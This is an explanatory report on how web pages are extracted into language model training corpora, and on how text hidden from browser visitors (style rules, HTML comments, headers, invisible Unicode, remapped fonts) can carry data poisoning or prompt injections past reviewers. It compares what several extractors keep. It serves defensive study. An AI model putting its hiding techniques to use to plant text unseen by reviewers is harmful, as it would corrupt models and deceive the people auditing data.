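# Hidden web page text in language model training data: what browsers show, what extractors keep, and the poisoning risk

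## How does a web page become training text, and where can the two part ways?

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text from very large collections of text, much of which comes from web pages. Before a page enters such a collection, called a training corpus, a program called an extractor converts its HTML into plain text, known as the extracted text. Visitors see the rendered page, which a browser draws on screen after applying the page's styles and running its scripts. The rendered page and the extracted text can differ. The central question about hidden text in training data is whether a person who checks a page by opening it in a browser, the natural way to check it, sees the text used to train the model.

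### What a browser does with a page

When someone requests a web page, the server sends an HTML file. It holds the page's words, wrapped in tags that mark them as headings, paragraphs, links and so on. A stylesheet, written in a language called CSS, sets the page's layout, colours and fonts, and can also make the browser hide part of the page. A script is a program, nearly always in JavaScript, that runs in the browser. Scripts open menus and load advertisements, and they can add, change or delete any text on the page.

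To show a page, the browser reads the HTML and builds a tree of its elements, the document object model (DOM). It fetches the stylesheets, scripts, images and fonts that the HTML mentions. The scripts may change the tree, and the browser applies the style rules to whatever the tree contains at that point. HTML is a small part of what the browser downloads. According to *Page Weight*, a chapter in HTTP Archive's yearly survey of how sites are built, the median mobile home page in 2025 had 22 KB of HTML, 77 KB of stylesheets and 632 KB of JavaScript.

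### From one page to a corpus

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the collection away. According to its *About* page, a typical crawl contains more than two billion pages, and a new one comes out about every month. The page also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered Common Crawl data. Some companies run their own crawls. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) name OpenAI and Anthropic among them, and remark that developers often treat their data curation methods as a trade secret. Outsiders can therefore follow only the public pipelines step by step. Wikipedia's article on Saturn is a convenient example, because Common Crawl uses it to illustrate its own files.

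The first step is the crawl. Common Crawl's crawler requests the Saturn page much as a browser would, and Wikipedia's server answers with HTML. A browser would also load the images, JavaScript and CSS that determine how the page looks, but the crawl archives only the HTML, as the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained in reply to a newcomer's question on the project's mailing list (Shawn, 2019, *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*).

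The server's raw response goes into a WARC (Web ARChive) file. Common Crawl's *Get Started* page shows the beginning of the Saturn record from 30 November 2024. The record contains the address, the time, the headers that the server sent, and then about 634,000 bytes of HTML. The crawler cut pages off at 1 MiB, roughly a million bytes, until March 2025 and has cut them off at 5 MiB since, according to a correction to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024).

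The next step is extraction. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) explains that this step is needed because people want to use models in ordinary language and because HTML is full of unhelpful material, including navigation bars, visual styling and "hidden elements". Common Crawl runs its own simple extractor and publishes the results as plain-text WET files. The WET record for Saturn, from an earlier capture in September 2023, is about 80,000 bytes long. Its title is followed by "Jump to content", "Main menu" and "move to sidebar", because WET extraction does not remove menus, headers or footers (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*, lecture slides).

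The sample Common Crawl uses to explain its text format, taken from a Wikipedia page, contains the line "Jump to content", which most visitors to the page never see. The link is meant to help people who navigate by keyboard, not to deceive anyone, and Wikipedia's styles keep it off the screen until someone reaches it with the Tab key.

Several older corpora, including C4 and the original Dolma, started from WET files. More recent ones start from the WARC files and use a different tool for main-content extraction, which tries to keep the article and drop the boilerplate around it. Li and colleagues report that FineWeb uses Trafilatura, DCLM uses Resiliparse and Nemotron-CC uses jusText, and each tool has its own rules for what to keep. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taking the text either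 from WET files or from WARC files processed with Trafilatura. The models trained on Trafilatura's text did better on standard benchmarks, and the team used Trafilatura for all of FineWeb.

The text is then filtered. FineWeb's basic filters drop URLs on a blocklist of adult sites, keep only text that a language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English, and apply rules of thumb for quality and repetition. This left roughly 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Other pipelines add a trained quality classifier. The pipeline for Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, scores each document and sets the passing score by topic.

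Many web pages contain the same text, so the next step is deduplication. FineWeb breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 hash values from them, arranged in 14 buckets of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in any one bucket. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that two documents have in common, the chance of a match under the standard formula for this technique, called MinHash, is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is about 77% for *s* = 0.75 and about 5% for *s* = 0.5, so the procedure removes near-copies of whole documents and mostly keeps documents that overlap less. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and further filters reduced the published corpus to 15 trillion. Training then adjusts the model to predict each next token in this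 text.

In FineWeb's documented pipeline, no step after extraction goes back to the HTML, the stylesheet or the rendered page. The filters use only a document's URL and extracted text, so they treat a sentence hidden from visitors like any other. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such filters work on whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text.

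### Static and rendered crawls

Common Crawl uses a static crawl, which stores the HTML as the server sent it, without running scripts. A rendered crawl loads each page in an automated browser and stores the result after the scripts have run. Graf and colleagues compared what the two methods capture of programmatic advertising, the ads that automated auctions place on a page as it loads. In the static HTML, they found only supporting code, such as empty containers, script tags and auction settings. In the rendered version, the containers held the ads, with their images, links and text.

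Articles can be missing for the same reason. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, 2023) describes how a growing number of sites send a bare HTML skeleton and a script that fetches the content from other servers and assembles the page in the browser. A static crawl of such a page stores the skeleton without that content. CNN's home page has worked this way since April 2015.

Crawlers have mostly stayed static because rendering pages is slow. *Archiving Deferred Representations Using a Two-Tiered Crawling Approach* gave that reason in 2015, and the gap is still large. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 8,800 addresses both ways and measured a median of 1.6 seconds for the static fetch and 19.7 seconds for the rendered one. A twelvefold slowdown is hard to accommodate when crawling two billion pages a month.

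Common Crawl, the source of many other corpora, collects pages without running JavaScript. Crawl4AI does run it, according to Graf and colleagues, so HTTP Archive's statement that AI crawlers do not run JavaScript is too broad.

### Hidden text and browser-only text

Hidden text, such as the Wikipedia link, is in a page's HTML but can't be seen on the rendered page. Browser-only text, such as an article that a script inserts, can be seen in the browser but is missing from the HTML the crawler stored.

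*Web Content Extraction* (2015) showed the home page of a data-mining conference in three versions: fully rendered, rendered without JavaScript, and as static HTML alone. Only the full rendering presented all the information. Most extractors at the time worked on the downloaded HTML, which the paper called bad practice. The text in the largest open corpora is still extracted from downloaded HTML.

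There are decent measurements of browser-only text. In the 2025 edition of the same survey, HTTP Archive counted a median of 340 words in the HTML that servers sent for desktop home pages, and 413 visible words after rendering. Zhang compared individual pages, computing the share of the rendered page's sentences and numerical facts that also appeared in the static text. The median was 98.5% over the 3,307 pages where both fetches returned real content, but 17.3% of these pages lost more than a tenth of those sentences and facts, and 2.3% lost more than half. Among pages whose rendered version had its main content, the static client got something unusable from 11.4%, often an empty shell. These page labels came from a language model, and the addresses were mostly pages on popular sites and pages cited for claims that experts had verified, so the percentages may not hold for Common Crawl as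 a whole.

Neither measurement is very informative about hidden text. Zhang's checks only whether the text on screen appears in the static text, so a static page could hold a thousand extra words without lowering its score. HTTP Archive's is the difference between two totals, so a page with a hundred words in a closed tab and another hundred that a script adds would show no difference.

Browser-only text leads reviewers of training data to approve words that never reached the model, which wastes effort and loses content. When a page contains hidden text, the model may train on words that nobody approved. Style rules that hide text survive in the WARC file if they are inside the HTML, but Common Crawl does not keep separate stylesheets, so an auditor who has only the WARC record may be unable to tell whether a paragraph was ever on screen.

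### Who could put hidden text there

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Prompt injection instead targets a finished model, using text meant to make it follow instructions when it reads a page. Graf and colleagues distinguish poisoning meant to make the model repeat certain claims or recommendations to its users from poisoning meant to damage the model itself, for instance by making it comply with harmful requests or answer certain phrases with nonsense. Poisoning may take few documents, and Graf and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 were enough.

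The simplest attacker is a site's owner, who controls the whole server response. An attacker can also become an owner. Graf and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can buy expired domains to which a published dataset still refers. An owner's server can also answer a crawler and a browser differently, and Zhang found sites that sent a bot check to the static client but not to the rendered one. However, the number of pages a crawler takes from a site limits the owner's reach. Under the limits that Nagel reported for 2022, Common Crawl took at most 1,000 URLs from a domain that was obscure or new to the crawl, and up to 35 million from the most prominent ones.

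An attacker who breaks into an established site also gains its standing with the crawler. They need write access to the pages, or to the template the site generates them from, and must keep that access until a crawler visits. Hidden text suits this attacker particularly well because the owner can look at the site every day and see nothing wrong.

A contributor, who posts through a form open to everyone on a site that others own, has the least control. A contributor can hide text only if the site accepts markup that hides it. If the site strips all markup from contributions, every visitor can read what the contributor posts.

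Contributions are usually reader comments, which are messages that visitors post under an article, normally in plain view. HTML comments are notes in a page's source code that browsers never display. When Li and colleagues write that Trafilatura captures comments, they mean reader comments, as do Graf and colleagues. The attacker that Graf and colleagues simulate posts ordinary visible text and cannot control which pages the crawler visits or what the filters keep. Their results are therefore direct evidence about whether outsiders can get text into a corpus, but only indirect evidence about hidden text.

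## Which parts of a page can software read and a person not see?

A browser's tree of elements holds nearly all the text the server sent, including text that no visitor sees. MDN's *Node*, a page in a reference manual for web developers, compares two properties that a script can use to read that text. `textContent` returns all the text inside an element, including hidden text and the code of any scripts and style rules. `innerText` leaves out elements that the styles hide, so the browser needs up-to-date styles and positions for the page, which MDN warns can take a lot of computation. An extractor that reads stored HTML without a browser can recognise hidden text only from what is in the file.

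How much information a program needs to detect hidden text depends on the text's carrier, meaning the place in the page or server response that holds it.

| Why a visitor does not see the text | Typical carriers | What a program needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The browser never draws this part of the response | HTTP headers, HTML comments, metadata, structured data, hidden form fields, alt text of an image that loads | The response and the rules of HTML |
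| The element's own markup hides it | The `hidden` attribute, `display: none` written in the element | The element and the elements that enclose it |
| A rule in a stylesheet hides it | An ordinary element with a class name | Every stylesheet, and the order of precedence between rules |
| Its position, size or colour hides it | Text that is off screen, covered, clipped, tiny or the colour of its background | The finished layout, with its fonts, images and window size |

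`display: none` makes the browser leave an element off the page altogether. It appears in two rows because an author can write it either in the element or in a stylesheet. The page looks the same to a visitor either way, but a program that reads only the element will miss an instruction in the stylesheet.

### Text that the browser never draws

Before the HTML, a server sends HTTP headers, which are short labelled lines that give details such as the date and file type. Browsers process these headers without showing them on the page, and a site can add its own. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched pages from Common Crawl and two other sources for instructions aimed at AI systems and found many in custom headers, most often in one called X-AI. Common Crawl stores headers in the WARC file but outside the HTML, so an extractor that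 receives only the HTML cannot pick them up.

The other carriers in this group are inside the HTML. Developers leave comments in the HTML and in the page's scripts and style rules. Metadata describes the page and includes the title, which browsers show on the tab, and often a summary, which social networks show when someone shares the link. Structured data describes the page to search engines. Its most common format, JSON-LD, is a block of labelled facts, such as a recipe's cooking time or a product's price, inside a script element. Hidden form fields hold values that the browser sends back to the server along with whatever the visitor typed.

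Browsers use ordinary style rules to hide most of the text that only software reads. The HTML standard, maintained by the industry group WHATWG, suggests a default stylesheet that applies `display: none` to metadata, scripts, style rules and templates (blocks of markup that scripts can copy into the page). A page's own stylesheet can override these defaults, but there is rarely a reason to, so in practice a program can recognize these hidden elements by name. The page cannot override the rule for hidden form fields, which the standard marks as taking priority.

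Noscript text and alt text are hard to classify because browsers show them only in some circumstances. The noscript element holds text for browsers that don't run scripts, typically a request to turn JavaScript on. The default stylesheet hides it only where scripts are running, so almost no visitor sees it, but a static crawl stores it as part of the page. Alt text describes an image for people who can't see it. Screen readers, which are programs that read a page aloud, announce it, and a browser may show it in place of an image that fails to load. Whether a visitor saw the alt text therefore depends on a separate image file, which Common Crawl does not keep, so a program has to assume that the image loaded.

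Khodayari and colleagues also found instructions in alt text and in data attributes, which store values for scripts. They classed headers, comments, metadata and structured data as non-visible without opening the page in a browser, but they needed a browser to tell whether text was visible in elements that browsers normally display.

### Text that the element's own markup hides

The simplest way to hide a paragraph is to put the `hidden` attribute on it. According to WHATWG's *User interaction*, a chapter of the same standard, the attribute marks content that is not yet, or no longer, relevant to what the visitor is doing, and browsers should not render it. An invalid value still hides the element, so `hidden="false"` has the same effect as `hidden`. An author can also set `display: none` in the element's style attribute.

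To detect either one, a program must also check the enclosing elements, because a browser that leaves out a section leaves out every paragraph in it. The program can still mistake visible text for hidden text. WHATWG warns that a stylesheet rule applying `display: block` to all elements would cancel the `hidden` attribute and make the text visible.

The open-source extractor *decruft*, whose source code is on Docs.rs, checks for hidden elements. It searches each element's style attribute for `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` and `opacity:0`. It also looks for the attributes `hidden`, `aria-hidden` and `inert`, and for a few class names that suggest an element is hidden. The check is fast enough to run on every element of a page because it loads no stylesheet and computes no layout.

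Some of these signals also match text that visitors can see. The attribute `aria-hidden` tells screen readers to skip an element, but the element stays on screen. The attribute `inert` stops visitors from clicking or typing in part of a page, but WHATWG notes that by default nothing shows that the part is inert. The search for `opacity:0` also matches `opacity:0.9`, which leaves text almost solid. An extractor that deletes everything this check flags will lose some visible text and keep any text that only a stylesheet hides.

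### Text that a stylesheet hides

Many pages contain text meant only for screen readers. Stanford University IT's *screen reader only content* describes a typical method. The site's stylesheet defines a class called `sr-only` that shrinks an element to a one-pixel square and clips any overflow. A page's author adds this class to any phrase that should be heard but not seen. Anyone who reads the HTML without the stylesheet rule sees an ordinary phrase with an unexplained class name.

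The label is only a convention, and a developer can choose any other name. WordPress, the publishing software behind many sites, calls its equivalent rule `screen-reader-text`. A program that works from a list of class names, as *decruft* does, can be wrong about what a class does because it does not read the stylesheets.

To tell without guessing whether an element is hidden, an extractor would have to fetch every stylesheet the page links to, find all the rules that match the element and settle the conflicts between them. Some rules apply only at certain window widths. For example, a navigation bar may be visible in a wide window but hidden on a phone, where a button opens it. *decruft* partly allows for this by ignoring a class name such as `hidden` if the element also has one that shows it again on wider screens. A single page can therefore hide different text on a phone and on a desktop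 computer, and a reviewer sees only what is displayed at their own window size.

Scripts also affect what is visible, because they add and remove class names as the page loads and as the visitor clicks. A program that has the stylesheets but runs no scripts may classify a panel as hidden even though it opens by itself a second later.

Common Crawl does not keep separate stylesheets, so an auditor has to get them from the live site, where the page may have changed since the crawl. When Khodayari and colleagues opened pages from an October 2025 crawl in January 2026, about a third of the instructions they had found in ordinary page elements were no longer there. The pages might have changed, or the sites might have shown something different to an automated browser. The team reloaded such pages in a normal browser window and checked them by hand.

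### Text that only the layout hides

Sometimes no single rule hides the text. White text is readable on a dark page and invisible on a white one, so a program can't tell from the text colour alone whether a person would see it. It also has to check what the browser drew behind the text, which requires the rendered page.

Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in Chrome without a visible window, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, found the text in the page's tree and examined the element that held it. Besides `display: none` and `visibility: hidden`, they tested for these conditions:

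| Condition | The text counts as non-visible if |
|---|---|
| Small box | its element is at most 1 pixel wide or high |
| Clipping | a rule cuts the element's visible area away |
| Tiny text | the font size is 1 pixel or less |
| Low contrast | the contrast ratio with the background is below 4.5 |
| Transparency | the opacity is 0 |
| Off-screen position | a large negative offset or indent moves it off the page |
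| Outside the window | the element lies outside the visible part of the page |
| Covered | another element is on top of it |
| Behind a layer | its place in the stacking order is below 0 |

Some of these conditions identify hidden text more reliably than others. Nobody can read text that is one pixel high, but some text below the contrast limit of 4.5 is legible. The contrast ratio is (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. White on white gives 1 and black on white gives 21. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines set 4.5 as the minimum for body text so that people with fairly poor eyesight can read it. The mid-grey that designers often use for captions, with the colour code #777777, has a ratio of about 4.48 on white, so it fails the test even though most people can read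 it without trouble. A study that uses this limit may therefore count some legible text as hidden.

Software also has to work out what is behind the text. Under the HTML standard, an element's background is transparent by default, so the colour behind a paragraph usually belongs to an enclosing element or an image. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a tool for finding hidden instructions in documents, gives the examples of black text on a black page and text covered by an image.

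To detect covered text, a program can query the browser for the topmost element at a given point. This can wrongly flag visible text, because a transparent layer over an article, such as one that makes a whole panel clickable, is topmost but hides nothing. Checking for text outside the window can also flag text that visitors can read. On a long page, most of the article is outside the window until the visitor scrolls, so the program must either scroll too or work out whether scrolling could bring the text into view.

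A browser's `innerText` property can return text that a person can't see. It follows the HTML standard's notion of "being rendered", which counts any element that the browser gives a box in the layout, even if it is off screen. A rendered crawl that saved `innerText` would drop text under `display: none` but keep text that is off screen, fully transparent or the colour of its background. Rendering a page gives a program the information it needs to spot such text, but the program still has to check for it.

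### Invisible characters and remapped fonts

All these tests ask whether an element is visible. A perfectly visible paragraph can still contain characters that a person can't see.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character so computers can store text, includes some characters with no shape of their own. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), a study of text on the software-sharing site GitHub that people cannot see but AI systems receive, searched for several kinds. Zero-width characters control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. Tag characters are an invisible parallel set of the basic letters, digits and punctuation marks. Variation selectors determine which of two forms of the preceding character is displayed. The study also searched for bidirectional overrides, which make the browser display characters in a different order from the stored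 one, so a person may see every letter and still read something other than the stored text.

A paragraph with extra characters that take up no room passes a check on elements, because its font size is normal, its contrast is good, nothing covers it and its box is the expected size. To find the extra characters, a program has to go through the text character by character. This search takes little computation because it needs neither a browser nor a stylesheet, and it works just as well on the extracted text as on the HTML.

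Invisible characters are not markup, so a site that strips all markup from visitors' posts does not remove them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) proposes that owners use these characters to mark their documents, and tested 130 of them in posts, articles and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. All 130 remained both in text copied from the page and in the page's source code, although some platforms had converted certain characters to another notation in the source. In PDF files, only 20 of the 130 both survived and stayed invisible. The web test covered only those four sites and did not check what an extractor would do with the characters.

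Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside many words, and a family emoji is several emoji joined by zero-width characters. A filter has to check where the characters occur and how many there are, because one between two emoji is normal but several hundred in a row between two English words are not.

Fonts can also make stored characters appear as different ones. A font assigns a shape to each character number, and a web page can supply its own font. If that font assigns the shape of "b" to the number for "a", the visitor sees "b" and the extractor reads "a". A harmless example is the symbol font Wingdings, which draws a smiling face for the letter J. This is why some emails end in a stray "J" on computers that lack the font.

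Tests of size, position or colour would not detect a remapped font. Neither would a search for unusual characters, because the stored letters are ordinary ones. A program would have to load the font and compare the shapes it draws with the stored characters, for example by running text recognition on a picture of the page. Khodayari and colleagues did not include this case in their conditions, so their counts don't measure how common it is.

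### Honest reasons to hide text

Web designers often hide text, mostly for the visitor's benefit. WordPress' *The CSS class screen-reader-text* gives the example of a "Read more" link. A sighted visitor can tell from the surrounding page where the link leads, but a blind visitor who jumps from link to link hears only "Read more" repeatedly, so the page's author adds the invisible words "about cute kittens". WordPress hides a table's caption in the same way.

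Labels meant only for screen readers have to use the hiding methods that look most suspicious to a program. WordPress explains that `display: none` would hide the words from screen readers too, and that some screen readers skip an element with a size of zero. That leaves a one-pixel box with its contents clipped, which meets two of the conditions in the table above. WebAIM's *Invisible Content Just for Screen Reader Users* recommends hidden text only for the few cases where the meaning is clear visually but may not be clear to screen reader users, and adds that long instructions for screen readers alone usually do more harm than good. A long invisible passage is therefore unusual even for accessibility text, although it may just be bad practice.

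Other text is hidden only until the visitor does something. An FAQ page shows the questions and opens each answer on a click, and a phone menu stays off screen until someone taps a button. The example for the `hidden` attribute in WHATWG's HTML standard is a game whose main screen is hidden until the player logs in, and the standard's default stylesheet hides dialog boxes until they open. A reviewer who doesn't click on anything will miss all of this, which may include the most useful text on the page, such as the FAQ answers.

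Search engines have long had to distinguish these uses from abuse. Google's spam policies forbid white text on a white background, text behind an image, text off screen, and text with a font size or opacity of 0 when the sole purpose is to manipulate search engines. They allow tabs, slideshows, tooltips and text for screen readers. Permitted and forbidden text can be hidden in the same way, since a menu may start off screen and a tooltip may fade in from an opacity of 0. Google's rule depends on the purpose of the hidden text, which the code does not record.

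Hidden text is not in itself evidence of an attempt to deceive. Even hidden text addressed to AI systems can be defensive. Khodayari and colleagues found site owners using it to ask scrapers not to reuse personal information. To judge intent, a reviewer has to read the text and check whether it fits its surroundings, as a label fits its link or an answer fits its question. A program that deletes all hidden text also deletes these labels and answers, some of which are worth training on.

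### Text on screen that the HTML lacks

Conversely, some text appears only in the browser, mainly because scripts add it to the page. Reader comments change often, but Graf and colleagues found, using test posts in a closed environment and pages in Common Crawl, that they are generally present as plain text in the static HTML.

Some sites store an article's text in the HTML as data inside a script element, and a script then builds the visible page from it. Browsers don't display the script element itself, but visitors still see the text. An extractor that skips all script elements, which is sensible on most pages, loses the whole article on such a site. Skipping template elements can cause the same loss, because their contents appear once a script has copied them into the page. A program can therefore rely on an element's name to tell whether its text is hidden only on pages whose scripts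 don't copy text out of those elements.

Stylesheets can also add text. *CSS Generated Content Module Level 3*, a draft from W3C, which sets the standards for stylesheets, states that they can display content that "does not come from the document tree", and gives numbered headings as an example. The author writes only the heading, and a style rule counts the headings and puts "3:" in front of the third. The number is in neither the HTML nor the document tree after scripts have run, so a rendered crawl that saves the tree also misses it.

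On many pages, the HTML standard's default styles display text that is not in the page's source. They number the items of an ordered list and put quotation marks around short passages that the author has marked as quotations. If an extractor does not add these numbers and quotation marks, a recipe that refers to "step 4" has no step labeled 4, and a politician's words appear to be the journalist's own.

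A style rule can add words as well as numbers. Suppose a health site lists common false beliefs about vaccines, and its stylesheet prints "Myth:" before each one. An extractor that reads the stored HTML misses the labels and keeps a list of false claims. A reviewer who checks the page in a browser will see the labels and find nothing wrong. Screen readers could miss such text too, so W3C's accessibility guidance used to treat adding it through a stylesheet as a failure. The guidance now says this is not always a failure, because browsers and screen readers have improved, but it still warns that visitors may be unable to select the text.

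## What does each extraction tool keep and what does it drop?

An extractor that works from stored HTML has no rendered page to check, so whether it keeps a hidden sentence depends on its developers' rules and the corpus builder's settings. Common Crawl's own extractor and three open-source tools produced the web text in many of the best-known open corpora.

| Source of the text | Corpora that used it |
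|---|---|
| Common Crawl's WET files | C4, the first Dolma |
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |
| Resiliparse | DCLM, Dolma 3 |
| jusText | The Pile, Nemotron-CC |

The entry for The Pile covers only the part that came from Common Crawl. The rest of the dataset consists of books, scientific papers, code and other collections.

The rules below come from the documentation of Trafilatura's latest build, Resiliparse's manual, and ports (rewrites of a tool in another programming language). The port of jusText follows version 3.0.2. The corpora are older than some of these rules. For example, FineWeb appeared in 2024, so its team used an earlier version of Trafilatura than the current one.

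### A page with one sentence in each carrier

A small page makes the rules easier to compare. Each sentence on it names the place where it sits.

```html
<html>
<head><link rel="stylesheet" href="site.css"></head>
<body>
<article>
<p>Sentence on screen.</p>
<!-- Sentence in an HTML comment. -->
<img src="soup.jpg" alt="Sentence in alt text.">
<p style="display: none">Sentence hidden in its own markup.</p>
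<p class="sr-only">Sentence with a telling class name.</p>
<p class="item-a">Sentence that site.css hides.</p>
<p class="item-b">Sentence that site.css moves off screen.</p>
<noscript>Sentence for browsers without scripts.</noscript>
</article>
<div id="comments"><p>Sentence from a reader comment.</p></div>
</body>
</html>
```

The stylesheet, `site.css`, is a separate file that Common Crawl would not store. Suppose it shrinks `sr-only` to a clipped one-pixel box, applies `display: none` to `item-a` and pushes `item-b` far off the left edge of the page. A visitor then sees the first sentence, the picture and the reader comment. Some tools treat short passages differently from long ones, so each sentence stands for an ordinary prose paragraph of about sixty words.

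### Common Crawl's WET text

WET extraction is the least selective of the methods because it does not look for the article. On the example page, it would keep the reader comment along with the article.

The WET sample includes Wikipedia's off-screen "Jump to content" link, which shows that the extractor ignores stylesheets. The two sentences that only `site.css` hides would therefore appear in the WET text. The paragraph with `display: none` in its own markup probably would too, since nothing in the published samples suggests that the extractor reads style attributes.

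HTML comments and alt text are probably missing from WET files. A parser stores a comment as a separate kind of node and alt text as an attribute of the image, so a program that collects ordinary text gets neither.

A team that starts from WET files, as C4's did, can't correct any of this because the tags and class names are gone. The paragraph that `site.css` hides looks the same as the visible one.

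### Resiliparse

Resiliparse is a toolkit for processing web archives, and its extractor has two modes. Plain mode converts the whole page, and main-content mode tries to keep only the article.

According to Resiliparse's manual page *HTML2Text*, plain mode extracts "all visible text nodes" inside the body of the page and skips only scripts, style rules and a few other elements that are generally invisible. "Visible" here describes types of element. A paragraph counts as visible because browsers normally draw paragraphs, even if its own markup contains `display: none`. On the example page, plain mode should therefore output all four paragraphs that the visitor can't see.

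In the manual's example, a heading contains a link marked `aria-hidden`. Plain mode outputs the heading as "foo Link", which matches what a browser shows, because the attribute hides the link only from screen readers.

The element-type rule works well for form fields. The same example page has a hidden field and two ordinary text fields. Resiliparse ignores form fields by default. If the user asks for them, it prints the contents of the two ordinary fields and leaves out the hidden one, which it can identify because HTML gives hidden fields their own type.

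Main-content mode adds rules that remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. It also removes invisible elements, "as far as they are possible to detect without rendering the page". It can detect the `hidden` attribute and an inline `display: none` because both are in the HTML file. It can't detect that `item-a` is hidden, because that rule is in `site.css`. A program can only guess that an element is hidden from a class name such as `sr-only`, and the manual doesn't list the names the mode looks for.

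In the manual's example, main-content mode also drops the word "Link" from the heading, probably because of `aria-hidden`, although the tool might instead be removing links inside headings. If `aria-hidden` is the reason, this mode deletes some text that sighted visitors can read.

Several defaults decide what else gets through. The reference page for the function, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, lists these:

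| Setting | Default in the reference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `main_content` | off | The tool converts the whole page |
| `alt_texts` | off | Descriptions of images are left out |
| `noscript` | off | Text for browsers without scripts is left out |
| `form_fields` | off | Form fields are left out |
| `links` | on | The address of each link follows its text |
| `comments` | `None` | Unclear for reader comments |

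The manual page contradicts the reference twice. It describes alt text as on by default, and its sample output includes the description "Some image". It also describes link addresses as something the user has to request. The two pages may describe different releases. It is safer to set `alt_texts` explicitly, because a pipeline that relies on the default could include every image description or none, depending on which page is right for the installed version.

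The `comments` setting controls whether main-content mode treats reader comment sections as part of the article. In Python, `None` often works as "no", but programmers also use it to mean "not set, decide later". Resiliparse always leaves out HTML comments, so it has no setting for them.

Another setting, `skip_elements`, takes a list of CSS selectors, which are patterns that match elements by type, class name or attribute. A corpus builder could use it to exclude a class such as `sr-only`, but the tool would still be matching names, so the builder would have to know them in advance.

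### Trafilatura

Trafilatura is a Python library that looks for the article on a page and removes what surrounds it. It works in several stages, any of which can drop a hidden sentence.

Trafilatura first cleans the page using two lists of element types, described in its *Settings and customization*. It deletes elements on one list along with their contents, and removes only the tags from elements on the other, keeping their text. The Rust library html-cleaning has a preset that copies the cleaning behaviour of a Rust port of Trafilatura. That preset deletes 50 types of element with their contents, including `noscript`, `nav`, `footer`, `form`, `dialog` and `figure`, and also removes HTML comments. If the Python original does the same, it removes both the noscript sentence and the HTML comment here, along with some things a visitor can see, such as picture captions inside a `figure`.

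The second list in html-cleaning has 18 types, including `template`. Removing only the tag leaves the template's text, which browsers don't draw, in the ordinary text of the page, where later stages can pick it up. This may recover the article on a site that builds its articles from templates, but on other sites it adds text that no visitor saw.

Trafilatura's source code searches for a section that looks like reader comments, takes the text from the first match that yields any, and deletes that section so that the article search doesn't find it again. Trafilatura's *Core functions* lists `include_comments=True` as the default, so the tool extracts comments along with the article unless the user turns them off.

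Trafilatura finds the article by trying a series of XPath expressions, which are search patterns that select elements by type, attributes and position on the page. The tests in kawat, another Rust port, give an idea of the order. The port first looks for class names typical of blog posts, such as `post`, and then for an `article` element. Names such as `content-main` come later, followed by the `main` element. Trafilatura's own code stops at the first expression that produces more than one piece of usable content.

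Trafilatura then prunes the section it has chosen. One set of XPath expressions, the overall discard list, removes unwanted parts by name. kawat tests for names such as the `id` `footer` and the classes `sidebar`, `navbar` and `share-buttons`. Another list removes images and their alt text, because `include_images` is off by default. A third removes teasers for other articles. Trafilatura also deletes blocks that are mostly links, using link density, the share of a block's text that sits inside links. The current code makes two passes over the page for this.

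None of these steps checks what a browser would display. An XPath expression can match the text `display:none` in a style attribute, or a word such as `hidden` in a class name. A discard list can therefore remove the two sentences on the example page whose markup shows that they are hidden, depending on which entries the release in use contains. XPath expressions can't match a rule in `site.css`, because the extractor doesn't have that file. The sentences in `item-a` and `item-b` are ordinary paragraphs inside the article, so Trafilatura should keep both.

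After pruning, Trafilatura clears every attribute from each paragraph it processes. This removes any sign that the paragraph was hidden, such as a style or class name, so a check for hidden text has to run before then.

Trafilatura searches more widely on short pages. If the paragraphs hold fewer than 750 characters, it also accepts text that sits directly in `div` elements, the generic boxes that make up most page layouts. If the result is still empty or under 250 characters, it prunes a copy of the whole page and collects paragraphs, quotations, code and tables from anywhere on it. This step can recover a hidden paragraph outside the article that would normally be lost.

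Trafilatura lists two fallbacks to its own extractor, jusText and readability-lxml, a Python tool that picks out the part of a page most likely to be the article. The `fast` option skips these fallbacks, but it is off by default. Two pages with identical hidden paragraphs can therefore give different results if different programs produced the final text.

Structured data can also get into the extracted text. Trafilatura normally drops script elements, but its separate `baseline` function, according to Trafilatura, looks for text in paragraphs or in JSON metadata. An older copy of Trafilatura's core module contains a search pattern for `articlebody`, a field publishers use to give search engines the full text of an article. Browsers never display that field. On an honest news site it holds the same words as the page, but HTML doesn't require the two to match.

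### jusText

jusText doesn't look for the article as a whole. It splits the page into paragraphs and judges each one. According to justext, the Rust port of version 3.0.2, it uses three measurements: the length of the text, its link density, and its stopword density. Stopwords are very common words such as "the", "of" and "and". A second pass then revises the verdicts by looking at each paragraph's neighbours.

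Stopword density separates sentences from lists of labels. In "The soup keeps for three days in the fridge, and it tastes better on the second day," eight of the 17 words are stopwords, or 47%. The menu "Home, Recipes, Shop, Basket" has none.

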